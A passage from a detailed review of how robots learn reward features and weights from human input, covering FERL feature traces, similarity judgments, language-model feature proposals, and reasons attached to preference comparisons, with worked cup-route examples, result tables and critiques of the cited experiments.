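Bobu and colleagues print this minus sign and describe the result as a reward, but in their experiments positive weights multiply things to avoid, so the weights act as costs. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same kind of update explicitly for a cost.

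In the cup example, suppose the owner demonstrates route B, and the robot starts with weights of 1 on closeness and 3 on height. With a step size of 1, learning goes as follows:

| Weights (closeness, height) | Route the robot plans | Totals for B minus totals for that route |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | A | (−0.7, +0.5) |
| (1.7, 2.5) | C | (−0.3, +0.3) |
| (2.0, 2.2) | C | (−0.3, +0.3) |
| (2.3, 1.9) | B | (0, 0) |

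The robot stops learning once it plans B itself. Its final ratio of closeness to height is about 1.2, while the owner's true ratio is 2. Learning good features therefore does not remove the ambiguity that a demonstration leaves in the weights.

In the online version, the robot already has some features and is carrying out the task when the owner pushes it. It bends the rest of its planned route to follow the push and checks whether its features can explain the change. If they can't, it pauses and asks for traces. It learns a new feature from them, adds it with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to update its weights. The update uses the same formula, with the bent route in place of the demonstration and the planned route in place of the robot's own routes.

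Suppose the robot has only a height feature when a push turns route A into route C. Height rises by 0.2, so without learning the missing feature, closeness, the robot would wrongly lower its estimate of how much the owner minds height. Once it has learned that feature, it finds that closeness fell by 0.4 and raises the weight on closeness from 0 to 0.4. It doesn't change the weight on height, because Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most. Earlier research had found that people can more easily correct one feature at a time.

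The features do not depend on either procedure. Bobu and colleagues note that any method that accepts features could set the weights, including one that learns from comparisons.

### Six features on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether an expert, someone familiar with the algorithm, could teach good features to a physical robot arm with seven joints. They chose six:

- height above the table
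- how far the cup is from upright
- horizontal closeness to a laptop, up to 30 centimetres away
- the same closeness, tested with the laptop in a position that did not appear in training
- closeness to a person, which extends three times as far in front of the person as to the side
- closeness to either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, to the line between them

The expert gave 20 traces for most features and 40 for the unseen laptop position and the two objects. Bobu and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of these traces, with ten runs for each number of traces. They compared the learned values with those from the true formula at 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach. Many of these states were far from any trace, so a network could not do well by memorising the traces.

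With more traces, the error fell for most features, and the result depended less on which traces the network received. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The two-object feature was the hardest, and after ten traces the network had learned its general shape but not the finer detail.

Much of the difficulty came from correlated inputs. The network received 27 coordinates for the robot's joints and the objects. Many of these change together when the arm moves, so a network can fit the traces by relying on the wrong coordinate. When Bobu and colleagues reduced the input to the nine coordinates that the two-object feature needs, the network learned the finer detail as well.

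Adding the hand's orientation made some features worse, so the main experiments used either positions or orientations, depending on the feature. Bobu and colleagues also tried making this choice automatically. They trained one network on each kind of input, using half the traces, and kept the kind that better predicted the other half. This method chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice led to a worse feature. The experiments also assumed that the robot already knew where every object was. With FERL, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for each feature, but someone still has to choose the network's inputs.

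### Against learning everything from demonstrations

The main baseline in the experiments was deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL below), trained on demonstrations alone. Bobu and colleagues chose some of its demonstrations to show a single feature and others to show how to trade features off.

In each of three online tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to the person. The missing feature and one known feature each had a true weight of 10, and the other known feature had a weight of zero. FERL learned from corrections and up to ten traces. Deep IRL learned from up to ten demonstrations, and its network could also use the two known features.

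FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than deep IRL's with any amount of data. FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while deep IRL's showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations the network received. Bobu and colleagues concede that much more data might fix this. They also used the learned rewards to plan routes for 100 pairs of starts and goals, and FERL's routes scored better under the true reward. When they generated 100 routes that were optimal under the true reward, those routes were more probable under FERL's learned reward than under deep IRL's.

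In the offline tasks, the robot had to learn a reward with one, two or three equally weighted features from scratch. These were the largest amounts of data that each method received, with the numbers of states worked out from the average lengths of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace:

| | One feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep IRL: demonstrations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
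| Deep IRL: states | 640 | 1,280 | 1,920 |
| FERL: traces | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| FERL: demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| FERL: states | 374 | 748 | 1,122 |

With only the table feature to learn, deep IRL eventually found a good reward and planned routes as good as FERL's. With two or three features, FERL learned a more accurate reward than deep IRL. Its routes were also better in those tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker, because Bobu and colleagues found a significant difference in route quality only after they excluded the easiest of the three tasks from their analysis.

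Whether FERL needs less human input depends on how we count it. In the offline tasks, FERL used about 40% fewer states than deep IRL but slightly more separate inputs, for example 33 instead of 30 with three features. The experiments did not compare how long people took to plan and give the two kinds of input. A short trace probably takes less time than a full demonstration, but an owner who has to teach ten features might still prefer to demonstrate the task.

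The tasks also favored FERL. In each one, the true reward was a weighted sum of features that the robot already had or that the expert taught it. FERL therefore started with the correct form of reward, while deep IRL had to learn both the features and how they combine. The tasks would have been harder for FERL if the owner had cared about something that nobody had taught, or if the laptop had mattered only when the cup was full. These experiments show that correct features help a great deal, but they don't measure how often people can supply a complete set.

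FERL's advantage seems to come from features that measure the right things. The linear form alone does not explain it. Bobu and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to between one and ten random features, produced by untrained networks, and these rewards did consistently worse than deep IRL in the offline tasks.

### Twelve novices in a simulator

To see whether people unfamiliar with FERL could teach features, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 participants from their campus. The pandemic ruled out sessions with the physical arm, so participants dragged a simulated one with a mouse. They watched a video, read a manual and practised on a feature for closeness to a person. After ten practice traces, they saw a picture of what the robot had learned and heard how they could improve. They then gave ten traces, without feedback, for each of three more features: height above the table, closeness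 to the laptop and asymmetric closeness to a person.

The features participants taught were far more accurate than those of untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with only 12 participants, a real difference could easily go undetected, and Bobu and colleagues expected novices to do somewhat worse. In questionnaires, participants tended to say that they understood how to teach and had succeeded. The evidence that they found the process easy was weaker, and several complained about controlling the arm with a mouse. Those who did better than average on all three features were also more confident before they saw the results, so a teacher's confidence may be a useful sign of how good the taught features are.

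All 12 participants had a technical background, and 11 were men. They were told which feature to teach and shown a picture of it. A real owner would first have to work out which feature was the problem, such as the route's closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this step. For the online version, they think it fair to assume that someone who has just corrected the robot knows what the correction was about. That may be optimistic, because a person can dislike a movement without being able to say which aspect of it is wrong.

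The novices' features were still useful when the robot lacked only one feature. Bobu and colleagues combined each novice feature with the known ones and used an expert's corrections to set the weights. The resulting rewards were significantly more accurate than those from deep IRL, even though the deep IRL demonstrations came from an expert who used the physical arm.

When Bobu and colleagues instead built the whole reward from novice features, FERL had no reliable advantage over deep IRL. They suggest that the simulator partly explains this, because distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen, and they point out that deep IRL again had expert data from the physical arm. Both points are reasonable, but experts' traces in the same simulator had produced features about as accurate as those from the physical arm, so the interface can't be the whole explanation. Accumulated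 error is another likely cause, because every feature in the larger offline tasks was imperfect, whereas the online tasks combined one imperfect feature with exact ones.

Even in this test, novices taught only part of the reward, because an expert gave the demonstrations that set the weights. A household robot would have to learn both the features and the weights from its owner, and the experiments do not show how well that would work.

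Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) revisited the FERL results in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers on how robots represent tasks. They report that rewards built from taught features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw input, but that the errors were comparable when the features were noisy. They conclude that this kind of structure is "useful only if correct". Their figures come from the same line of experiments as the FERL results, so they are not an independent replication.

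### Why traces may help, and where they fail

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why traces might teach more than demonstrations. Demonstrations have to convey both what matters and how to trade it off, while traces let the robot learn these separately. Traces also cover states that a good demonstration would avoid. The robot may never see a competent person carry a cup over the laptop, but every laptop trace begins there. Finally, a trace shows how the feature compares between individual states, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a route.

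These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them. FERL differed from deep IRL in the kind of input it used, the form of its reward and the order in which it learned. A version of deep IRL that also trained on the traces would have helped show how much each difference contributed.

Some features are hard to teach this way. An owner may want the robot's movements to feel comfortable, but comfort is so abstract that it is unclear where a trace should start or how it should continue. Features that change suddenly are also awkward to teach. If the cup must never cross a line on the table, the feature jumps at the line and stays constant on either side, so a trace cannot show it decreasing gradually. Even with a concrete preference, such as slowing down near objects, the owner may have to think about which traces would be informative.

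Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could choose the starting states itself. It could train several networks on the same traces and ask for a new trace where the networks' predictions disagree most. They also suggest showing the owner what the robot has learned, so that the owner can reject a bad feature before it enters the reward. They did not include either idea in their experiments.

### Later versions

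Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, repeated part of the feature-learning experiment on a different robot arm. They taught the table, laptop and person features both by moving the physical arm and by moving a virtual one through a headset. For each feature, they collected 20 traces with each method and trained on ten random subsets of ten traces each. The two methods gave similar errors overall, but the virtual arm gave a lower error on the laptop feature. A translucent column above the virtual laptop made it easier to start traces in the right place.

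A virtual arm is also safer, since teaching a real robot what to avoid can mean putting it in a dangerous position. But Ngui and colleagues did not test whether the features led to better rewards, and they gave all the traces themselves.

Another difficulty is that objects move. A FERL network learns from the positions of the arm and all the objects together, so if the laptop stays in one place during training, the feature may remain tied to that spot on the table. Bobu and colleagues moved the laptop between traces to prevent this, which requires more work from the teacher. Lourenço and colleagues warn that a robot could mistake this failure for a missing feature and keep adding near-copies to its list. They propose shifting the old feature along with the object and checking whether it then explains the owner's correction. In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, this let the robot reuse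 its laptop feature without new traces.

FERRET, the method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, also lets people give traces by moving objects instead of the arm. This helps when a cup stands right beside the laptop, because moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Neither FERL nor any of the paper's three new models could learn from such arm traces that only the laptop mattered.

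When only the laptop moved in the traces, a model that received the hand's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the true one. FERL still failed because its input contained too little information about the scene. It also learned the same feature for open and closed cups, even though the laptop mattered only for open ones, because its input did not include whether a cup was open. Two of the new models, which represent the scene as a network of related objects, had almost no error for closed cups, but they tended to mark too wide an area around the laptop as undesirable. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study.

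FERL's input is also only a few dozen coordinates, far less data than a camera produces. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) worked with point clouds, which represent objects as large sets of points in space. They replaced traces with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a mug is near a can. Such labels are much easier to give than precise numbers, though each one covers only one scene.

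Their method first trains a small network on the labels, using object positions and sizes that are available in a simulator. That network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, which provide enough data to train a second network on the point clouds. With 500 original labels, which would take an expert about ten minutes to give, the second network was at least 80% accurate for most of the nine concepts tested. A network trained on point clouds with only the original labels did no better than chance on six of them. A program supplied the original labels, and performance held up when up to about 10% of them were wrong. Bobu and colleagues caution that random errors may be a poor model of the mistakes people make.

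## Getting features from similarity judgments and language

To give a feature trace, the owner has to know which feature the robot lacks and how to make it rise or fall. People can also reveal features without isolating them, by judging whole routes or by describing what they want. A neural network or a language model then has to work out the features, which may not have names the owner would recognise.

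### Which two are alike?

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that two behaviours seem alike to a person when they match on the features the person cares about. The robot shows three trajectories, and the person picks the two most similar. The person doesn't have to name any features or say which trajectory is best.

A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers (six in the experiments), known as a representation. Training moves similar trajectories together and pushes the odd one away. If the person picks P and Q as alike, leaving N, the loss is:

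loss = max(0, d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α) + max(0, d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α)

Here d is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The loss is zero when N is farther from both P and Q than P and Q are from each other, by at least α.

Suppose the network outputs closeness and height for each of the three cup routes. The squared distance is 0.18 between B and C, 0.20 between A and C, and 0.74 between A and B. If the owner picks B and C as the similar pair and α is 0.1, the loss is 0.08. All of it comes from A being only slightly farther from C than B is. Training would then move C towards B or away from A.

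The owner would have answered differently if differences in height had stood out twice as much, because A and C would then have seemed more alike than B and C (0.32 against 0.45). So the answers partly depend on how heavily the person weighs each feature, although Bobu and colleagues meant them to be independent of any particular preference. Some participants in their user study reported trouble trading off two features when they compared trajectories.

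The first tests used a small grid and a simulated robot arm, with a program that answered questions according to four true features. Bobu and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could recover those features from the representation. They also used the representation to learn rewards from comparisons, and checked how often these rewards predicted new comparisons. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL beat all the alternatives on both measures, including representations trained on comparisons and those trained without human input. With 100 answers, it had no advantage on the arm. An untrained network often did better than one trained on comparisons, probably because the trained network had learned features that were only correlated with the preferred behaviour.

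Ten people then gave 100 similarity answers each about a simulated arm, a table and a laptop. The representation trained on all their answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also helped the robot learn the preferences of a person whose similarity answers Bobu and colleagues had left out of the training, which suggests that a group could share the teaching. But the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers had also told participants which two features to consider, so the study doesn't show that similarity answers can uncover features nobody had thought of.

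The six numbers also have no names. The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole representation doesn't change it. One number could combine closeness with height, and another could be the difference between them. A second network then computes the reward from all six, so there is no single weight for the laptop that an owner could inspect.

### Learning a feature and its weight together

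Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used ordinary comparisons to add one learned feature to four hand-coded ones. Their setting was a driving simulator, and the hand-coded features covered lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car. The reward was still a weighted sum, but a small neural network computed the fifth feature:

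reward = weighted sum of the four hand-coded features + w₅ × learned feature

Training adjusted the network and all five weights to make the driver's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons for learning and another 75 for testing. The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. With only the four hand-coded features, the robot's preferred route was almost the same for nearly every driver. Adding the learned feature made the routes differ from driver to driver. They still stayed on the road and avoided the other car, except for the one driver for whom training had failed.

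The learned feature captured something about driving style, but it's hard to say exactly what. For one driver, it combined driving straight, keeping clear of the other car and staying on the road. It also could not distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind, because its inputs included only the distance between them. Adding an input about their relative position and speed fixed this for that driver.

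A learned feature can also make the hand-coded ones harder to interpret, even though Katz and colleagues kept those partly to preserve interpretability. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Anyone who read that weight as the importance of heading would have overestimated how much those drivers cared about it.

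### A language model that proposes the missing feature

A language model can name a feature from the start. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes ALGAE, a method that needs only a few demonstrations and a description of the task. The robot first plans the best route under its current reward. A language model compares this route with the person's demonstration, names the one feature most likely to explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's behaviour is close enough to the demonstration.

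In the cup example, the robot might have height as its only feature and plan route A, while the owner demonstrates route B. The language model would probably name distance to the laptop as the missing feature. The robot can then estimate that feature's weight from the demonstration, without relying on the language model for it.

Peng and colleagues tested four missing features on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. These scores are for tasks with new goal positions, where 1 is the best possible route and 0 the worst:

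| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features, weights learned | Language model chooses features and weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

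Learning from the raw state was hardly better than choosing a route at random. Asking the language model for every feature at once helped, but the model tended to list irrelevant ones, which gave the reward too many weights to fit. ALGAE avoided this by adding features one at a time. Its advantage was clearest for the laptop and absent for distance to the person, where the language model did just as well without seeing a demonstration. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, ALGAE's advantage was larger when the room was cluttered, because the language model on its own included the robot's position relative to every object.

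These tests made the problem easier in two ways. ALGAE compared routes on the true features to determine when to stop, but a household robot would not have access to those features. The prompt for the arm also described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, a strong hint that height might matter.

### Editing the list in words

Adding features one at a time can still produce a long and overly specific list. A robot that learns to avoid a laptop and later a phone has two features when "distance to electronics" would be enough. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can respond to a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding a feature, broadening an existing one to cover similar objects, or removing one that seems irrelevant.

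In seven small navigation tasks, each requiring a different combination of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE matched it when the only problem was a missing feature, but scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave scores that varied widely, from 0.64 to 0.99. When the researchers ran each edit separately, the model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for broadening and 3.8% for removing. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error, though a wrong edit would not necessarily change the robot's route.

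Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm over five rounds. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance and for understanding what they meant. However, the researchers chose the route the corrections were meant to produce, so the study tested whether people could put a given preference into words, not whether FLEX could discover people's own preferences.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also uses a language model to make a reward apply more broadly, but without changing the reward itself. The model infers a purpose from demonstrations, such as packing art supplies, and uses it to match new objects to the old ones. For that purpose, it matches modelling clay to a paintbrush, whereas matching by appearance might pick a dish scrubber and matching by name a toothbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, matching by purpose worked better than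 matching by appearance or name. The language model replaces the people who judge similarity in SIRL, so they don't have to give hundreds of answers, but the result depends on the model inferring the purpose correctly.

### Instructions that mark what to ignore

*Masked IRL* uses language to narrow the robot's attention without defining features at all. People supply demonstrations, each with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's state consists of 19 numbers for the position and orientation of its hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. A language model marks each number as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. Training then penalises a reward that changes when random noise alters an irrelevant number:

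masking loss = sum over states and irrelevant numbers of |reward after the change − reward before it|

full loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss

Suppose the instruction is about the laptop, but shifting the person's position changes the reward from 5.0 to 5.4. This adds 0.4 to the masking loss, while a change from shifting the laptop adds nothing. The network can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant, if doing so improves its fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty. Deleting the marked numbers worked much worse when the language model had chosen them, probably because the network could not recover information deleted by mistake.

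The simulated preferences covered five features, each to be sought, avoided or ignored. A network given the same instructions but trained without the masking loss needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match *Masked IRL*. On a physical arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, *Masked IRL*'s routes fell short of the best available ones by 44.8% less than that network's did. With perfect masks, the improvement was 59.4%. The mask has readable labels, so an owner could check that the robot was ignoring the person's position. But the reward is still the output of a neural network, so this check wouldn't show how the robot valued distance from the laptop.

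Real instructions are often vaguer than these. If the owner says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest route and suggests what the owner wanted to avoid. For six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%. With instructions that were clear from the start, it was 79%. But the model also marked slightly fewer of the relevant numbers after clarification, 88% instead of 91%. The rewards came from the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the reward results are somewhat optimistic.

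### Features from a language model, weights from comparisons

Language models can also write the features before the robot has done anything. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this with a method called EARS. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss what people might want from a task and write a short program for each measurable feature, with an estimated range for its values. EARS then creates hypothetical trajectories by drawing feature values at random from these ranges, and learns a linear reward from comparisons between the trajectories.

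For the cup, a question might compare (closeness 0.2, height 0.9) with (closeness 0.6, height 0.1). These values don't have to come from a real route, so EARS can ask about height even if a shelf keeps every real route at the same height. Each pair differs in at most two features, to make the choice easier.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS with asking a language model to write the entire reward directly, in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic. They scored each reward by how well its ranking of 500 trajectories agreed with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one insulin task, both methods received the same realistic description of the goals, and a language model also answered the comparisons for EARS. EARS scored 0.85 and the direct method scored 0.27. The direct method did no better with a much more detailed description based on the code of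 the true reward, scoring 0.21. EARS did better in most of the other tasks, but in one traffic task it scored about zero, against 0.27 for the direct method.

EARS also did well with answers from the true reward. That evidence is weaker because the program that gave the answers was fitted to the same 500 trajectories that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used for scoring. They have not yet tested EARS with human answers, and they acknowledge that people may struggle to judge trajectories that could never happen.

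One explanation for these results is that language models are better at judging which outcome fits a description than at choosing numerical weights. *MAPL* (2026), a method for training walking robots, addresses the same weakness by having a language model compare behaviours on each objective separately and training one scoring network per objective. The objectives have names, but the networks that score them are opaque. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with an existing list of features and uses a language model's relevance ratings to shorten it before the robot asks a person anything.

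### Unnamed, ambiguous and merely typical features

An owner can't refer to features that have no names. If a SIRL representation mixes closeness with height, the owner can't tell the robot to ignore height, and can only answer more questions about whole routes. But similarity judgments and comparisons may capture things that people find hard to describe, as the learned driving feature seems to have done. A language model is unlikely to propose a feature for the way a particular person likes to overtake.

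Words avoid this problem but can be ambiguous. A demonstration clarifies "Stay away" only if it singles out one object. If the cup passes far from both the laptop and the person, *Masked IRL* can keep both readings, one of which may be wrong. Language can also mix features with weights. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" is mostly about how much the laptop matters, but FLEX ignores that part of the correction.

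The most serious weakness of features from a language model is that they reflect what people typically care about. This does no harm if an owner only gives a feature an unusual weight. Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a small espresso kept close to the laptop, so that the rest of the table stays clear. A robot with a laptop feature can learn this from demonstrations by reversing the sign of the weight. A missing feature is a bigger problem. In FLEX's coffee task, a wooden bowl is a distraction the robot should learn to ignore. If the bowl were an heirloom that the owner wanted to protect from spills, the language model might still remove it from the list. ALGAE could make a similar mistake by attributing a detour around the bowl to a nearby laptop.

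Both papers acknowledge that their methods depend on the language model's common sense matching the user's preference. Their experiments give little evidence of how often it doesn't, because the simulated users wanted ordinary things, such as avoiding lava or keeping coffee away from electronics. *Masked IRL* did include unusual preferences, such as wanting the cup near the laptop, but the robot could learn them because the instructions stated them outright. Most of the language-model methods for robots used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in wording and code, but even a perfect reading of the scene would not reveal that a bowl was an heirloom.

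## Asking people which features matter

A language model may overlook an heirloom bowl, but the bowl's owner could say that it matters. A comparison shows which route someone prefers but not why, so one sentence giving the reason might replace many further comparisons. How many it replaces depends on whether people know their own reasons, and on how the learner interprets what they say and what they leave out.

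### Adding "why" to a comparison

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, wanted a car to learn its passenger's preferred driving style. Demonstrations can mislead here, because people think they want a car that drives as they do but prefer a more defensive one. In their method, a person watches two simulated drives and picks the better one, as in an ordinary comparison, and then also says which feature was most responsible for the preference. The reward is a weighted sum of seven features, including speed and distance to other cars.

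The learner treats the second answer as another noisy choice, this time among features:

P(naming feature f) = exp(β × weight of f × gap in f) / sum over all features j of exp(β × weight of j × gap in j)

The gap is the absolute difference between the two drives on that feature, and β is a separate rationality parameter for feature questions. A feature is a likely answer if it counts heavily and differs a lot between the drives. As printed, the formula makes a strongly disliked feature an unlikely answer, because its weight is negative. Using the absolute value of the weight avoids this, and Basu and colleagues did so when they estimated β from pilot data.

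Suppose the cup's owner has weights (2, 1) and prefers route B to route A. Closeness contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the difference and height contributes 0.5, so with β = 1 the owner names the laptop as the reason with probability 0.71. For an owner with weights (1, 2), the probability is 0.43. These are the same as the two owners' probabilities of choosing B. B is better on closeness and worse on height, so an owner who picks B has already shown that closeness counted for more. The reason only repeats that evidence, moving the odds in favour of (2, 1) from about 1.7 to one to about 2.8 to one.

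A reason tells the learner more than the choice alone when one route is better on both features. Route B beats route D (closeness 0.3, height 0.9) on both, so the learner can't infer anything about the ratio of the weights from the owner choosing B. But if the owner names the laptop as the main reason, then 0.2 w_L is at least 0.3 w_H, so w_L/w_H must be at least 1.5, a tighter limit than the learner got from a demonstration of B.

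To choose its questions, the learner searches a pool of 7,000 prepared pairs for the one likely to rule out the most candidate weights. It first calculates how much probability each possible answer would remove:

volume removed = sum over candidate weights of P(weights) × (1 − P(answer given those weights))

It then averages over the answers it expects, treating each combination of preferred drive and named feature as a separate answer.

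In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, asking for reasons led to more accurate weights and better driving than comparisons alone. Basu and colleagues also kept the comparisons free of errors and varied only the quality of the reasons. With random reasons, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone, and it learned faster as the reasons improved.

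Letting simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. For one set of true weights, the probability that the learner gave to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the learner also tried to predict which questions people would skip, that probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected an improvement. They suspect that their method of choosing questions works badly when the learner models people this way.

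Ten students then answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. Each student saw how a car would drive under each of the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and the students chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. Basu and colleagues matched the methods by number of pairs shown, not by time, and the students answered up to twice as many questions for that car, so the gain for a given amount of effort is less certain.

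Feature questions may also make comparisons more reliable. In the pilot study, β for comparisons was 5.65 when a feature question came with them and 1.6 when it did not. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that increase in β would raise the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. The participants thought the extra question helped them compare. But the learner had also chosen pairs that differed on only a few features, which probably made the pairs easier to judge.

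### One sentence about the cup

The owner could also make a general statement without comparing routes. "The laptop matters more than height" means that w_L is greater than w_H, which removes half of the possible ratios. Demonstrating route B had the same effect but required someone to carry the cup.

Saying "height does not matter" tells the robot more, because it sets w_H to zero. The robot then only needs to know whether closeness is good or bad to rank every route. With more features, each such statement leaves one fewer weight to learn. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, halving the number of features more than halves the number of demonstrations needed.

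These translations depend on the units of the features. If the robot measured height in centimetres instead of metres, w_H would shrink a hundredfold, but the owner's sentence would stay the same. Comparing weights makes sense only if the features share a scale, which is one more reason to rescale them as FERL does. The translation may also depend on which choice the owner has in mind. "The laptop mattered more" implies a ratio of at least 5/7 if it explains choosing B over A, but at least 1.5 if it explains choosing B over D.

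### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked for more detail about each pair. Their main example is a forager choosing between mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour and smell. The forager says which mushroom is better overall, and also which one has the better colour, the better smell and so on. The learner minimises a combined loss:

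full loss = (1 − m) × comparison loss + m × feature loss

Both losses use the Bradley-Terry model. The comparison loss applies it to the total rewards of the two mushrooms, and the feature loss applies it to the part of the reward that comes from each feature. The parameter m sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.5 worked best. A monolithic reward could not use the feature loss because it has no separate parts to compare.

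The two kinds of answer complement each other. If the cup's owner prefers B's closeness and A's height, the robot learns that both features are undesirable, but not how to trade them off. It learns that from the owner's overall preference for B.

Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe which features were important, and assume that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. The learner can then swap the values of the unmentioned features between the two items and keep the same preference. Suppose someone prefers an item with feature values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2), and says that the first feature was the reason. The learner infers that the person would also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1).

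With a linear reward, the two preferences require:

10 w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0

10 w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0

So w₁ must be negative or zero, but w₂ can still be positive or negative and up to ten times as large as w₁. Treated as strict constraints, the two preferences imply only that the second feature could not have reversed this particular choice. Training on them has a stronger effect, because the new pair mirrors the old one with respect to w₂, so their combined loss is lowest when w₂ is zero.

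One description can produce many such pairs. If a person mentions one of six features and the mushrooms differ on the other five, there are 31 possible swaps. Peng and colleagues swap only values that appear in the original pair. They considered it less cautious to assume that an unmentioned feature never matters and fill in any value.

In simulations with perfect answers, combining feature preferences with swaps produced accurate rewards from fewer pairs than using either alone, and comparisons alone did worst. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A second experiment used descriptions people had written about flights, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 identified which of eight features were relevant to each description. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than comparisons alone, even though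 the descriptions were often messy.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and split them into three groups of 12. The first group gave only comparisons, the second also gave a preference on every feature, and the third gave both plus a description. Rewards learned from the third group's answers were the most accurate. The second group found the task harder and more frustrating than the first group did, and took longer. The third group showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time.

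Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature. But the people who gave descriptions had to judge every feature too, so it is odd that they reported less trouble. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort. The participants were also following reward functions the researchers had given them, so the experiment shows that people can report the features in a rule they have just read, which is easier than explaining a preference of their own.

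### Reason tags

A simpler option is to let people pick their reasons from a menu. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road routes. For each preferred route, the annotator also selected one or more tags, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learned to predict both the preference and the tags. A simulated vehicle then trained on the learned reward and a task reward for reaching the goal safely.

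The vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a vehicle trained on the task reward alone. That second vehicle had no human reward at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tags helped. Another experiment does, because it trained reward models on the same data with and without tags. It also tested regularisation, in this case a penalty on rewards that are very large or change abruptly. The learned reward counted for either 0.1 or 0.2 relative to the task reward:

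| Reward model trained on | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Annotators' preference at 0.1 | Annotators' preference at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons and tags with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The last two columns come from three annotators who judged pairs of routes without knowing which reward had produced them.

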